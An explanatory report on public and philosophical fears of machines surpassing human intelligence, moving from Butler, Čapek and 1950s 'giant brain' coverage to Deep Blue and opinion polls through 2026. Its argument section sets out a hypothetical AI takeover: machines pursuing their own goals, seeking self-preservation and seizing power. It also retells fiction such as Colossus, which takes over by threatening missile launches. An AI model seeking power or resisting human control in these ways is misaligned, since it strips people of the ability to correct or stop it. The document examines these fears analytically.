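# The fear that machines will surpass human intelligence, and how philosophers have judged it

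## What people fear about machines smarter than themselves, and how such a fear can be judged

People who fear that machines will surpass human intelligence worry that computers will do intellectual work better than people, and that people will be worse off as a result. In *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964), Gilbert Burck, a staff writer at the American business magazine Fortune, tried to sort this worry into its parts. The term artificial intelligence (AI), for the attempt to make machines do what would count as thinking in people, was then only eight years old. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined it for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, as Fortune (2024) noted in a look back at Burck's article.

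Burck listed three fears. The first, which occupied newspaper columnists, was unemployment so widespread that the government would have to step in. The second was that computers would become so intelligent, and even creative, that most people would sink into a humiliating and inferior role. Third, some feared that people would be tempted by the machines' neat answers to stop making important decisions for themselves, including moral and social ones. The second fear can be called loss of standing (no longer being the most intelligent beings known, apart from any physical danger), and the third abdication (handing to machines decisions that people ought to make themselves).

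Abdication can look ordinary. Burck took an example from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, in which planners let a computer plot the route of a new highway from physical measurements, and the calculation ignores whether the road will be ugly. Johnson and Kobler also worried about military systems that react so fast that the officers nominally in charge have no time to decide anything.

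Burck was fairly relaxed about these fears. He thought the warnings one-sided but worth heeding, and expected competition to punish any company that let a machine do its thinking. He reported the psychologist Ulric Neisser's warning against giving shallowly motivated machines social and military decisions, and the IBM researcher Arthur Samuel's reassurance that whoever instructs a machine must understand more than the machine does. He also argued that the fear of abdicating decisions to machines would become "academic" if computers ever surpassed human brainpower in the broad sense, because their judgments would then be better too. This conclusion is too hasty, because a machine might reason better than any person and still pursue the wrong goals, and there may be decisions that people ought to make for themselves even when a machine would make them better.

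The article opens with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice, but Burck's list of three leaves out destruction, which would probably come first today. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described a fear more fundamental than the usual worries about new technology, that AI may end "the era of human control". Many leading researchers signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People fear that they will no longer be able to correct or stop the machines that shape their future, and that this loss of control will end in extinction.

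Unemployment can be set aside, because a power loom can put weavers out of work without being smarter than they are. The rest of this report discusses the fears that do concern intelligence, which are loss of standing, abdication and loss of control.

### What "smarter than us" can mean

A machine surpasses people when it does better than they do at intellectual work, but the claim is vague until someone says how much of that work it covers. Samuel taught a computer to play checkers, and by 1964 it consistently beat him. It surpassed him at one task and threatened nobody. The MIT researcher Marvin Minsky made a claim about many tasks when he told Burck's readers to expect machines that would "in many ways be smarter than men" within thirty years. In its strongest form, the fear is that machines will surpass people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

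A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual field. Writers usually distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, roughly as a person does. Some arguments that AI is dangerous assume less than superintelligence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out premise by premise, requires only that machines outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion.

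An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord includes a permanent collapse of civilization and a dystopia with no way out, while Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, proposed using the term mainly for extinction, because most of the public argument is about that. The wider sense is better for sorting fears, because someone may dread a future in which humanity lives on under machines it cannot remove. The ruin can also be gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover by an uncontrollable machine with damage to economic and political institutions that builds up slowly until some shock brings down what is left.

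### The parts of the fear

A person who fears smarter machines usually believes three things: that machines will surpass people (the capability claim), that people would be worse off if that happened (the harm claim), and that it will happen soon enough to matter to them or to anyone they care about (the timing claim). The fear itself is an attitude the person has in addition to these beliefs.

People often accept some of these parts without the others. Many enthusiasts accept the capability claim and look forward to such machines. Someone else may accept both the capability claim and the harm claim but not worry, because they expect the machines in five hundred years. A person can also believe the gloomiest forecast and feel no fear. So anyone who objects to the fear has to say which part they dispute. Showing that Minsky's thirty years were too few, for instance, would weaken a claim about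 timing but not the other parts.

### One sentence taken apart

Suppose someone says: "Computers will be smarter than us, so they will take over." It sounds like an argument. But professors are smarter than most people at a good many things, and professors have not taken over. To get from the first half of the sentence to the second, the speaker needs something like this:

1. Machines will surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, or at least at the kinds that bring power.
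2. Those machines will pursue goals of their own, steadily and over long periods.
3. The goals will conflict with what people want.
4. To reach the goals, the machines will try to take power from people.
5. The attempt will succeed, because people will lack the means or the time to stop it.

A speaker may conclude that machines will take over. Neither that conclusion nor the claims used to support it are frightening by themselves, unless the speaker adds that life under the machines would be worse than life without them.

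Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. The original sentence was not a valid argument, but the longer version more or less is, and philosophers disagree about whether it is sound.

Those who hold that no machine can be our intellectual superior reject the capability premise, which is enough to reject the whole argument. Others accept that premise but doubt that a very intelligent being's goals would conflict with ours, because they expect it to be wise or kind as well. The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The premise about taking power depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. Swoboda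 and colleagues give self-preservation as an example, since a machine that no longer exists cannot achieve any goal. The premise that people would fail to stop the machines often depends on an intelligence explosion, in which each machine builds a better one, faster and faster.

Two other groups object to the structure of the argument more than to any one line of it. Some see the danger in human beings and in trusting machines too far. They deny that a machine needs goals of its own to do great harm, since its owners may use it against others, or everyone may hand it power without a struggle. Others think that being surpassed is itself a loss, so for them the first premise is already bad news, even without a takeover.

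Only those who believe superior machines would endanger humanity accept all five premises on the list, and they mostly replace "will" with "probably". If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. A long argument can therefore be weaker than it feels. But a third is still a very large chance of losing control of the future, and it doesn't include the other ways this might happen.

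The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use a much shorter version of the argument in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). Its two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Together these entail that AI will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say which premise is false. The paper sorts these accounts, which it calls "survival stories", by what makes the premise false. The short version is clearer but less detailed, because its second premise covers goals, power-seeking and the failure of human resistance without separating them.

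Arguments against the fear also have hidden premises. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the case made by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He assumes, without saying so, that it is extraordinary to claim a machine could destroy humanity, which is much of what his opponents dispute. He also argues that it is contradictory to imagine machines able to destroy the world and yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following makes them go wrong. If he is right, that argument for danger is unsound, but the machines could still be dangerous, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

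### Three standards for a fear

So far this is a matter of belief. Philosophers of emotion also ask, in more than one way, whether the fear itself is a good response.

Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni, in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, start from the idea that fear is about something, such as a snake or an exam, and point out that it evaluates its object as a threat. They also distinguish a passing episode of fear from a lasting disposition to feel it. Fear of smarter machines is mostly a disposition, which a person can have even while asleep or thinking about something else.

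A fear is fitting when its object really is dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a swimmer who fears a shark alongside. If the shark is actually a lifelike replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control, the fear is not fitting, but it is still warranted, because the evidence available to the swimmer suggests danger. A fear can also be judged by whether it is useful, which here depends on whether it leads the swimmer to act sensibly.

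Because these machines do not yet exist, nobody can observe them to check whether the fear fits. People can examine its warrant now, meaning the arguments and evidence for it. A fear can have either fit or warrant without the other. Someone in 1964 who dreaded computers only because of a Frankenstein film had an unwarranted fear, even if computers later turned out to be deadly. A fear's popularity does not settle whether it fits, either. *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a theory on which being fearsome means meriting fear, not merely causing it.

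The encyclopedia treats fear of flying as unfitting because accidents are so rare. The same judgment may not apply to an equally rare event that would kill everyone. Two people who agree about the odds of extinction may still disagree about whether fear of it is fitting, because one gives more weight to the size of the loss.

In *Précis de Philosophy of Emotion*, the philosopher Christine Tappolet (2024) argues that an emotion justifies the matching belief by default. If I am afraid of a bear, I have some reason to think it dangerous, unless I also have reason to think my fear misleads me. But every emotion needs a basis, and a bear in plain view is a better one than a superintelligence, which we can only imagine or infer. Tappolet also thinks that fiction trains our fears by the same processes as real life, as when we watch a doll torment a character and become uneasy about dolls. This training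 can go wrong and produce a phobia.

This makes possible a debunking explanation, an account of why people would hold a belief whether or not it were true. An everyday example is "You only think that because of the films." If such an explanation is correct, it removes the default trust that Tappolet allows. It does not show that the machines are harmless, and it does not apply to anyone who reached the belief by argument.

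Keltner and Newman, of the Greater Good Science Center at Berkeley, use "fear" for the response to a certain and present danger, such as a knife at the throat, and "anxiety" for the response to an uncertain future. By that usage, most of what people feel about superintelligence is anxiety. Charlie Kurth, who defines anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", thinks its bad reputation is undeserved. *The Anxious Mind* (Kurth 2018) describes the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who after more than 400 brain operations still uses his rising anxiety as the signal to stop cutting. At its best, anxiety makes people cautious and prompts them to look for information. Kurth distinguishes it from an anxious mood, which has no definite object and leads to no particular precaution, but makes everything look more threatening. Much of the unease about computers may be a mood of this kind.

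One of the most common complaints about the fear is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Critics who make this complaint are also judging the fear by its usefulness. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the complaint premise by premise and found the causal steps weak. For example, funding for generative AI had soared, but the success of ChatGPT explained that more simply than talk of extinction did. Even if the complaint were sound, it would give people a reason to talk less about extinction without showing that the machines are any less dangerous.

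## Public fears of thinking machines from 1863 to 1997

The fear of superior machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer. Butler had read *On the Origin of Species* and thought that machines were evolving too, much faster than animals. He argued that people were breeding their own successors by keeping the machines that worked well and improving on them. He predicted that machines would eventually rule, and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to us.

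Butler thought people would probably be better off under the machines than before. The machines would need people to feed and repair them, so they would look after us about as well as we look after our livestock. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, because the loss of standing bothered him. The letter is at least half a joke, but the position makes sense, because someone can object to being a pet without expecting cruelty from the owner.

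In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveler gets into trouble for carrying a watch in a country that has banned machinery. Long before, a scholar had convinced the inhabitants that machines would one day become conscious and take over. After a civil war, they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. The scholar grants that machines have little consciousness yet, but replies that a mollusc doesn't have much either, and higher animals still evolved. He thinks machines could take over without rebelling, because people already depend on them so heavily that most would starve without them, and machines could gain control too gradually for anyone to object.

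The Czech writer Karel Čapek added the idea that the machines would kill people. His play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and soon reached New York and London, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labor. Čapek's robots are artificial workers made of something like flesh. They are clever, with excellent memories and no feelings, and they are harmless for years. They become dangerous only after a scientist at the factory alters some of them to be more like people, and they begin to want things. The robots then organize, declare themselves stronger and more intelligent than humans, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

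### Giant brains

In February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC (the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer), giving the public a real machine to attach these stories to. It filled a large room and could add 5,000 numbers or do fourteen ten-digit multiplications in a second, according to Winegrad and Akera's *A Short History of the Second American Revolution*. The official press release, quoted in the Centre for Computing History's *ENIAC is announced*, soberly described "a new machine" that would revolutionize the mathematics of engineering. The Associated Press called it a "30-ton monster", in a story that the blogger cablecarguy reproduced in *ENIAC 75* (2021). Newspapers also called it an "electronic super-brain", a "Mechanical Einstein" and "a mathematical Frankenstein". A few months later the magazine Mechanix Illustrated printed a picture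 of ENIAC on top of a drawing of a human brain.

ENIAC's engineers had also prepared the machine for show by putting halved ping-pong balls over its small neon bulbs, as the columnist Edward Willett recounts. Films and television copied the glowing lights for decades. In *ENIAC*, the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin (1995) points out that other large computers were already running, and she thinks this one stuck in the public mind because of its dramatic unveiling.

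The headlines may express less fear than they seem to. "Monster" may just mean "very big" when it describes a thirty-ton machine, and a brain is not in itself frightening. Edmund Berkeley, an early promoter of computers, made the phrase "giant brains" famous with his book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949). *This Day In Information* (2010) quotes a passage in which he compares the machines to a brain "made of hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves". Extracts in *Giant Brains* show him giving ENIAC a father, the Army's Ordnance Department, and saying that it earns its living by "electronic thinking". Berkeley was delighted by these machines and expected them to relieve people's minds as much as printing had relieved their writing hands.

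Still, some articles described machines as having outclassed their readers. The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), by the journalist John Kobler, described "electronic monsters" that solved in seconds problems that would take the reader hours. Kobler wrote that an hour's work by IBM's largest calculator was worth about ten years with pencil and paper. The headline was about smartness in general, but the comparison covered only arithmetic.

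In December 1951, the CBS journalist Edward Murrow interviewed WHIRLWIND, a US Navy computer, on the television program *See It Now* and admitted to "considerable trepidation". The computer displayed a greeting to him on its screen. Murrow asked the engineer in charge, Jay Forrester, to confirm that it had a human element, as if seeking reassurance.

For the presidential election of November 1952, CBS brought in UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers. The network's news director, Sig Mickelson, worried that viewers were not ready for so much technology, so CBS presented the machine gently and half as a joke. The console in the studio was a prop, and the real computer was in Philadelphia. At half past eight, with about 5 percent of the vote in, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Eisenhower, which forecasters had not expected. The programmers trusted the opinion polls more than their own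 machine and held the prediction back for two hours. It was within four electoral votes of the result.

People who worried about machines outdoing experts now had a good story, but the reviewers weren't especially frightened. Jack Gould of the New York Times called UNIVAC "more of a nuisance than a help". Four years later, ABC turned the rivalry into entertainment by setting the pollster Lou Harris against a computer under the title "Man vs. Machine".

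Fiction writers used the same image for comedy as often as for horror. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* describes *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), in which a naval computer with a "cortex" and "grey matter" helps its users win at roulette. Computers in films of the time often serve greed, gambling or seduction. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), by contrast, an American defense computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world by threatening to fire the missiles it controls.

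### The builders on the radio

*Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) examines the BBC's radio talks on thinking machines from 1946 to 1956, which the corporation often commissioned from researchers instead of journalists. In one of the earliest, in November 1946, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist whose theory had inspired Butler, announced that the National Physical Laboratory would build a computer. He hoped it would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did.

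A month later the mathematician Douglas Hartree objected to the comparison. He accepted that a computer showed a limited kind of judgment when it chose between two courses depending on an earlier result, but he said the programmer had to think out all the possible courses beforehand. In 1951 Hartree repeated that the machine followed its instructions "literally and blindly". Alan Turing, who warned that same year that machines might outstrip people, answered him in a broadcast within days. Turing agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but said we need not know what the consequences of our orders will be.

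Other speakers compared machines with animals. In 1948 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter promised listeners a mechanical tortoise that would moan in cold weather and nestle against its owner's leg. The tortoises he actually built steered toward lights and around obstacles. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson thought a real tortoise would find such a machine "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

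There is very little fear in these talks. The philosopher Wolfe Mays joked in 1956 about a cybernetics congress whose badges showed a goose-stepping robot. But Jones knows of only one speaker, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who recognized that computers might cause social trouble. Wiener worried that factory owners would get rich while their former workers had no jobs. The talks are better evidence of what scientists argued about than of what the public felt. Many were broadcast on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow network, which the BBC estimated had 1 percent of the radio audience in 1949.

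### "Only what it's told"

American computer makers cared how the public felt about computers because they had machines to sell. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, a historian who found boxes of cartoons and clippings about threatening computers in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a furious boss tells an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, since it has an electronic brain for that. Office workers who had watched efficiency experts study their jobs did not believe managers who promised that nobody would be fired.

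The industry responded with a large publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress. Its central message was that computers only do what people tell them to do. Kobler had told readers of The Saturday Evening Post nearly the same thing in 1950. He also cited Harvard's Howard Aiken, who insisted that computers "can't think any more than a stone", and IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, who promised that no machine could take the scientist's place. The message also appealed to professionals, some of whom were so hostile to the idea of intelligent machines that the computer scientist Paul Armer wrote a paper about their attitudes.

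Some evidence supported the campaign on jobs. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies in which a new computer affected 2,800 employees, only nine of whom lost their jobs. He adds that this figure is a bit misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

The slogan was a weaker answer to fears about machine intelligence than it sounded. A computer does follow its program, which was a fair reply to anyone who imagined ENIAC forming plans of its own. But as Turing had pointed out, that doesn't mean the programmer can foresee the result. Arthur Samuel's checkers program followed his instructions and still beat him. The slogan also doesn't address the fear of badly chosen orders, which a perfectly obedient machine will carry out. Even computer enthusiasts grew tired of it. The hobbyist magazine Creative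 Computing (1977) listed it as "the stupid computer myth" and complained that it constrained people's thinking.

### Who made the image

In a 1993 article, Martin argued that a large part of the public in the 1950s and early 1960s came to see computers as brains "smarter than people, unlimited, fast, mysterious, and frightening". From opinion polls and newspaper coverage, she concluded that journalists were mostly to blame for this myth of an "awesome thinking machine", because they used misleading metaphors and exaggerated, while computer scientists tried to correct them. In her view, the myth weakened somewhat when people began to encounter computers at work in the early 1970s.

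Natale and Ballatore, in *Imagining the thinking machine*, reply that this understates the scientists' responsibility. They collected 1,240 articles on artificial intelligence and related fields from the index of Scientific American and about 600 from New Scientist, and closely read about 100 from each. Both magazines published articles by leading researchers, and the idea of the thinking machine appeared there too. In 1950 Grey Walter suggested in Scientific American that engineers had copied their own brains without realizing it. The mathematician John Kemeny saw no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between people and machines. Writers in both magazines also tended to assume that computers would soon do whatever they could not yet do. Skeptics also kept the idea in circulation, since each attack gave it more space in print.

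The two accounts can be reconciled. The evidence supports Martin about 1946, when the official release used the word "machine" and newspapers used "brain" and "monster". Natale and Ballatore's material begins in 1950, so it can't show who started the image, but it does show that researchers kept it going. The BBC talks support them too, since Darwin was comparing his computer to a brain within months of the ENIAC headlines. Hartree, however, behaved just as Martin says computer scientists did. The scientists were divided, and journalists could quote whichever ones they liked. Natale and Ballatore chose their 200 or so articles for relevance, so the sample can't show how common the image was among researchers generally.

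Calling the image a myth does not necessarily mean it was wrong. Martin uses the word to mean an exaggeration. Natale and Ballatore use it to mean a story that organizes how people think about a technology, and they say such a story may be true.

### What the early surveys measured

Martin's phrase goes back to a survey of Americans' attitudes to computers that Robert S. Lee conducted in 1963 and published in 1970. It was the first serious attempt to measure public feeling. Lee asked people to accept or reject statements about the machines. Some were about usefulness, such as that computers would help bring about a better life for the average man. Others were closer to Butler's fears: that the machines "make you feel that machines can be smarter than people", that the individual would not count for much anymore, and that computers might someday be running our lives.

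Lee found two attitudes in the answers, one toward the computer as a beneficial tool and the other toward it as an autonomous thinker that aroused awe and a sense of inferiority. The attitudes were independent, meaning that how strongly a person held one barely predicted how strongly they held the other. The same person could expect a better life from computers and still find them unnerving. If Lee was right, advertising the usefulness of computers would have done little to make them less frightening.

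One of Lee's statements, however, was worded "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". People who agreed may have been reacting to the phrase "electronic brain" as much as to computers, which few people in 1963 had ever seen. Lee measured how this image affected people, which is not quite the same as what they believed about the machines.

Later pollsters mostly asked about other things. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), which represented the computing profession, surveyed American adults with Time magazine. A 1972 report, probably on the same survey, was titled *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns*. One concern was that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number. In 1971, 54 percent agreed and 40 percent disagreed.

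David Ahl, the founder of *Creative Computing*, repeated some of the questions between February and July 1975. His *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reported how 843 people in the United States and Germany responded to 17 statements. Only 37 percent of the adults now agreed that computers dehumanize society, and 50 percent disagreed. Ahl took this as a positive shift in attitude. Young people were more pessimistic than adults on several points, and only 61 percent of them agreed that the computer is a mere tool "like a hammer or lathe", compared with 73 percent of adults.

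Ahl's respondents may not have been typical of the public. About a third had training or experience with computers, a very high share for 1975. His magazine also printed the questionnaire as a classroom exercise, in which each student was to fill in one copy and interview an adult for the other (Creative Computing, 1976). If the 1975 respondents came from such groups, the fall from 54 to 37 percent may be due more to who answered than to any change in opinion. Ahl's counts are also inconsistent. He writes that 36 percent of the respondents were young people or students, but the table of results lists 543 young people and 300 adults, which would make it 64 percent.

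None of the 17 statements was about machines becoming smarter than people, which limits the survey's use here even more. Donald Michie had asked computer scientists about human-level machine intelligence in 1972, but Ahl asked the public about credit ratings, jobs and election forecasts. The pollster Louis Harris found much the same everyday concerns around 1980. Sixty percent of Americans thought computers had improved life and slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*. The older fear may have persisted, since such polls didn't ask about it.

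Perry Morrison reused Lee's questionnaire in Australia for *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983). He found much concern that computers would put people out of work and dehumanize them, and disquiet about the control computers could have over people's lives. He suggested that attitudes might have become more negative since Lee's study, but he was comparing Australians in the 1980s with Americans in 1963, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of country. Concern about computers' control over people's lives is also not necessarily fear of losing control to a thinking machine. It could equally be concern about a bank using a computer to refuse a loan.

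### Deep Blue

On May 11, 1997, in New York, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. Kasparov had won their first match the year before, though he lost the opening game and wrote afterward in Time that he had sensed a new kind of intelligence across the board. Before the rematch, Newsweek put him on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". After Kasparov lost the rematch, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote an essay called "Be Afraid". The second game alarmed Krauthammer most, because the computer won it with the patient maneuvering that people had thought was beyond machines. Kasparov found that game so humanlike that he suspected a person had helped.

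Others lowered their opinion of chess. After the 1996 match, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. IBM took the same line on its website, as it had in the 1950s. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and the company's short answer was that it did not use artificial intelligence.

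The covers and columns show how editors and writers framed the match, but they are poor evidence of how many people worried about it. Deep Blue had surpassed the best human at chess and could do nothing else. But chess had long stood for intellect in general, so losing at it could feel like a larger defeat, and most of those who minded felt it as a blow to human pride. Few people, if any, expected Deep Blue to take over, and IBM soon retired it.

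## What opinion surveys since 2015 show

Pollsters in the 1970s mostly asked about credit ratings and jobs. Pollsters now also ask whether machines will become smarter than people, but they seldom keep the same wording for long. Our World in Data noted in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) that most surveys are snapshots and that comparable long-run data on AI are rare. Most of the useful evidence comes from the United States, and nearly all of it dates from after late 2022, when ChatGPT gave the public an AI they could try.

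### Whether machines are smarter already

At the start of April 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,099 American adults how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". According to YouGov's *AI* (2026), 10 percent answered that it already is, and another 44 percent thought it very or somewhat likely. So a little over half accepted the idea in some form, while 27 percent rejected it and 19 percent were not sure. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives figures for March 2025 of 13 percent for "it already is" and 47 percent for likely. With margins of error of about four points, that is no real change, although AI improved a great deal over the year.

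YouGov has also reported that the share of Americans who consider computers more intelligent than people has doubled since 2022. This is compatible with the flat figures for AI, because the question was about computers and the comparison starts earlier. But the choice of noun clearly affects the answers. For *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), YouGov asked 2,177 adults in February and March 2026 about "a technology" instead of AI. Nineteen percent said that a technology more intelligent than people already existed, almost twice the share who said a month later that AI was more intelligent. Some of them may have been thinking of calculators or search engines.

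In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 adults whether AI could think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33 percent said better, 29 percent said worse and 25 percent said about the same. The share who said better was about three times as high as in April, probably partly because the question had changed. The April question compared AI with "people", which could mean humanity at its best, and the average person is an easier standard to beat. Respondents adjusted their answers sensibly to the comparison. They put AI far ahead of a toddler, about level with a college professor, and slightly behind the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. More of them also said that AI thinks better than they do than said it thinks worse.

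On questions that need factual knowledge, 44 percent of respondents thought AI better than people and 18 percent thought it worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent thought it better and 28 percent worse, while on creativity 25 percent thought it better and 37 percent worse. Those who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three. About half of American adults do not use chatbots at all, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), so many of these opinions come from people with little experience of AI.

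YouGov's April respondents also compared AI with professionals at 22 activities. Forty-seven percent thought it was better at translating languages, 26 percent at scientific research, and 10 percent at complex ethical decisions. Their expectations for ten years later were surprisingly similar. The figure rose to 28 percent for research and 13 percent for ethical decisions, and no activity gained more than nine points. This fits poorly with the 44 percent who think AI will probably surpass people. Perhaps many of them expect that to happen much more than ten years from now, or don't think of intelligence as being good at a job.

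Other pollsters have found similar caution. Gallup (2026) reported that Americans increasingly view AI as comparable to people, but not better. According to the research firm Public First, 55 percent of Americans believe AI will reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56 percent a year earlier. They expect it to be significantly more intelligent than people by the end of the 2040s.

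Few people seem to want AI that surpasses human intelligence. Only 23 percent of Public First's respondents thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44 percent had not known that leading AI companies were trying. In Britain, YouGov found that 37 percent of people were comfortable with the idea of AI as intelligent as a human and 50 percent were not. For an AI more intelligent than the average human, which is a much lower threshold than superintelligence, 26 percent were comfortable and 60 percent were not.

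Of the answers in these polls, the British ones come closest to measuring a sense of lost standing, but only roughly. Half the respondents disliked the idea of a machine that was merely their equal, but some may have feared that it would take their job or escape control without minding being surpassed. Robert Lee's 1963 survey measured the feeling more directly by asking whether computers made people feel that machines could be smarter than they were.

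### How many people fear extinction

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The first large survey, in April 2023, had 20,810 respondents. Other polls have used different wording. For Yahoo, YouGov (2025) asked how likely several predictions about AI were, including that it would destroy humanity. Public First asked about the size of the risk in a poll for Politico, which the conservative outlet Blaze Media covered in *Poll* (2026). Two more national polls followed within weeks, one in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

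| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | March 2025, 1,132 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 37% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov for Yahoo | October 2025, 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
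| YouGov | March–April 2026, 1,099 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, via Blaze Media | September 2026, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| ABC, via The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | Level of risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | 33% high risk |

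Only the three YouGov results on concern can be compared directly, and they show no steady rise. Concern in April 2026 was about the same as three years earlier, after a dip in between. It may well have grown since, because warnings from AI researchers filled the news in September 2026, and the last three polls in the table were taken during or just after that. But comparing Quinnipiac's 73 percent with YouGov's 45 percent can't establish a trend.

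The autumn polls also produced different figures for how many Americans feared extinction, depending on how fear was measured. Within about a month, 33 percent saw a high risk, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk, and 73 percent were concerned.

Much of this spread makes sense if the answers are read as rough probabilities. Someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity should tell Yahoo's pollsters that this is "not very likely", could reasonably tell Politico's that the risk is significant, and might well tell YouGov that they are very concerned. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, and he meant it as a warning. None of the polls in the table asked for a probability, so they cannot distinguish people who expect extinction from people who think it improbable but consider the risk far too high.

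It is hard to believe that most Americans expect AI to destroy them, as the Yahoo figure of 53 percent seems to suggest, because other answers in the same list are difficult to reconcile. Sixty-four percent said it was likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. Sixty-one percent said it was likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 percent must have called both of these outcomes likely.

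Those two beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, but few people can have thought through how they fit together. Between 53 and 64 percent of respondents called each of the five predictions at least somewhat likely, whether it was hopeful or gloomy. The results include no "not sure" option, and "somewhat likely" was the most popular answer every time, so many respondents probably meant little more than "I suppose that could happen". The 20 percent who called the destruction of humanity very likely are a better guide to firm belief, and that figure is close to the 17 percent in Politico's poll who were almost certain of it.

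Naming a danger also makes people worry about it. In another survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov asked 1,128 adults in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Fifty-five percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic, and fewer chose AI. So nearly half the country can worry about AI when a pollster asks about it alone, yet people choose older dangers more often when they have to pick.

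Even showing respondents a list prompts their answers, so pollsters could learn more from what people bring up unasked, but they rarely report it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports one such answer, which Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, gave to the Associated Press after it polled Americans in October 2026. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *Terminator* and said he had no idea where it would all end.

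### Extinction beside other fears

Theusch's order of priorities is typical. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 63 percent of respondents were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 54 percent about privacy and 45 percent about jobs. Only 18 percent were very concerned about the end of the human race. The ABC poll used different wording but produced a similar ranking: 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing and 54 percent of rising inequality, compared with 33 percent for extinction. People may rank extinction lower because they think it is less likely or further off, not because they think it matters less.

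Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In 2026, 79 percent told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent the year before. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 percent. In YouGov's April survey, 64 percent expected fewer jobs in the country, but only 36 percent of workers were concerned about losing their own jobs or having their hours or pay cut.

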